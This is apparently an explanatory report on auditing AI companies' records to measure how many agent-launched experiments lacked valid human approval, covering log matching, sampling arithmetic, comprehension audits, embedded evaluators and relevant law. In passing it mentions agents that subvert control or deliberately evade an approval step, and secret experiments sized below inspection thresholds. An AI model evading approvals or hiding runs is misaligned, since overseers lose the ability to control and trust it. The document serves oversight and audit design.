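To check the unapproved share, an outside auditor should start with the scheduler's log, taken directly from the cluster, rather than the company's list of experiments. The auditor first combines restarts and continuations into runs and sets aside the runs that people launched. A program can then look up the approval for each remaining run and check that it was given before the launch, had not expired, covered the run's configuration, and had room for the run within its limit. A run that fails any of these checks has no valid approval, even if its record lists one.

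The auditor should also compare the GPU-hours in the run records with the cluster's own total, since a gap would point to unlogged runs. Bodkin and colleagues think that covert research at a large company would be hard to scale up, because companies don't let projects use large amounts of computing without tracking what those projects produce. This is less reassuring for small runs, since a gap of 40 GPU-hours could be a rounding error or a secret experiment.

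### How many approvals to sample

A program can match every run to an approval record, but it can't check whether a person really gave the approval or whether the request described the experiment honestly. Someone has to read the request and the agent's transcript, and perhaps talk to the approver. That takes time, so auditors can review only a sample of runs.

Let p be the fraction of approvals that have such a fault. An approval picked at random is sound with probability 1 − p. If the picks are independent, all n of them are sound with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore:

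chance of finding a fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 10% of approvals are faulty and the auditor examines 22, the chance that all 22 are sound is 0.9^22, or about 9.8%, so the chance of finding at least one fault is just over 90%. Bodkin and colleagues use the same calculation to plan audits of researchers' understanding. The first three rows below are theirs, and the last row comes from the formula.

| Fault rate | Sample for a 90% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
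|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

These sample sizes don't grow with the size of the company, so 22 is enough for 1,000 approvals or 100,000. But random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. If one approval in a thousand hides a dangerous experiment, a random sample of 22 has about a 2% chance of including it. Auditors should also pick some high-risk cases, such as the largest runs, and keep those results separate from the random sample, because deliberately chosen cases can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

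A clean sample also doesn't prove that faults are rare. If 10% of approvals were faulty, about one auditor in ten would still find nothing wrong in a sample of 22. If auditors recognise only half the faults they examine, they would detect faults in about 5% of approvals, and would need to examine 45 instead of 22 to have the same chance of finding at least one.

The independence assumption matters most for experiments. Fifty runs in a sweep share one approval, so an auditor who picks 22 of them has in effect checked one decision 22 times. It is better to sample approvals first and then check a few runs under each.

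### Testing whether people understood the work

A person may give a genuine, honestly described approval without having understood the experiment. Comprehension audits are meant to catch this. Auditors would choose a contribution, study its code and records without telling the team, and then call a meeting at short notice. The people responsible would spend up to about ninety minutes explaining the design, the process and the results. They could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

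The team passes if every important aspect has at least one person who can explain it. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field knows. Answers learned the night before shouldn't count, because the test is of what people understood when they did the work. If a team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the contribution until the team has fixed the problem. Bodkin and colleagues don't want individuals to be blamed, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to cheat.

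No company has tried this yet, and Bodkin and colleagues say the grading rules need practical testing. An auditor checking the unapproved share could use a shorter version, sampling approvals and asking each approver what the runs were meant to test and what would have made them refuse. A company could then publish the proportion of approvers who answered adequately next to the unapproved share.

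### Evaluators inside the companies

Matching and sampling require an outsider to see a company's internal records, and two companies began to allow something like this in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

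When METR assessed how fast Anthropic was progressing, it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. A team of that size could use a program to match a month of launches to approvals, but could question only a few of the approvers.

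Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority Anthropic can't revoke. He wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced the terms, but his point about authority still applies. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to avoid conclusions that would end that access. A count that a program can repeat gives some protection, since a different evaluator could run the same match and would get the same number.

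OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. They get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to both Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

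None of the four organisations has announced that it will count launches or approvals. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse model internals to help monitor and debug training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the project closest to this subject, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study, among other things, whether models try to subvert control during internal use, and might find an agent that deliberately evaded an approval step.

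Apollo Research's terms would also make it hard to publish what approvers say. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher admitted approving requests without reading them, Apollo might have to prove it from the logs before publishing it. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could at least say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

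*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a scope that would suit the count better. Evaluators would examine, at a minimum, how companies monitor their internal agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. The assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. An evaluator who already had the permissions and the monitoring data would need little more than the scheduler's log to calculate the share.

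### Whether any law requires it

No law appears to require a company to report how many of its agents' experiments had human approval. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has a related requirement. According to the passage that Chan and colleagues quote, a large developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A company could describe its approval rules there without giving any figures.

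New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are also mainly about managing severe risks and reporting serious incidents, and neither seems to require a count of this kind. A general duty to document risk management might cover approval records, depending on how regulators interpret it. Bodkin and colleagues explain that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. That rule applies to a product's design and doesn't require anyone to approve an experiment.

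White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a UK parliamentary committee that the company's chief executive had proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement to keep humans in the loop. Such a law would have to define "in the loop", and human approval before an experiment launches is one of the few definitions an inspector could check.

### What to keep confidential

The same letter shows how confidentiality can hinder checking. The committee had asked for the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic. White refused on 4 December, giving the same reason Anthropic had given for the redactions, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report, but not to withhold it from a committee that would keep it secret. He asked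 for a confidential copy by 11 December.

His distinction fits the count because totals are more sensitive than percentages. Chan and colleagues rate data on computing use as highly sensitive because it shows a company's resources and how productively it uses them. They give the survey of high-stakes decisions the same rating because it could reveal strategy. Permission lists can expose security weaknesses. If a company published the exact size below which nobody checks a run, an intruder or an agent with bad aims would know how large a secret experiment could be.

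A company could therefore publish the percentages, its definitions and a summary of its permission rules. Regulators could receive the totals and the full list confidentially, and embedded evaluators could examine individual records on the company's premises. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments publish some confidential data only as totals for the whole industry, though that would hide a company whose share was far from the average.

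The company could also let outsiders check that nobody rewrites the records later. At the end of each month, it would publish a cryptographic hash of the log, a short code that a program calculates from every entry. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but changing even one approval time would produce a different hash. An auditor who first saw the log a year later could recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. A match wouldn't prove that the entries were true when the company made them, so the auditor would still have to check them against the cluster's own logs.
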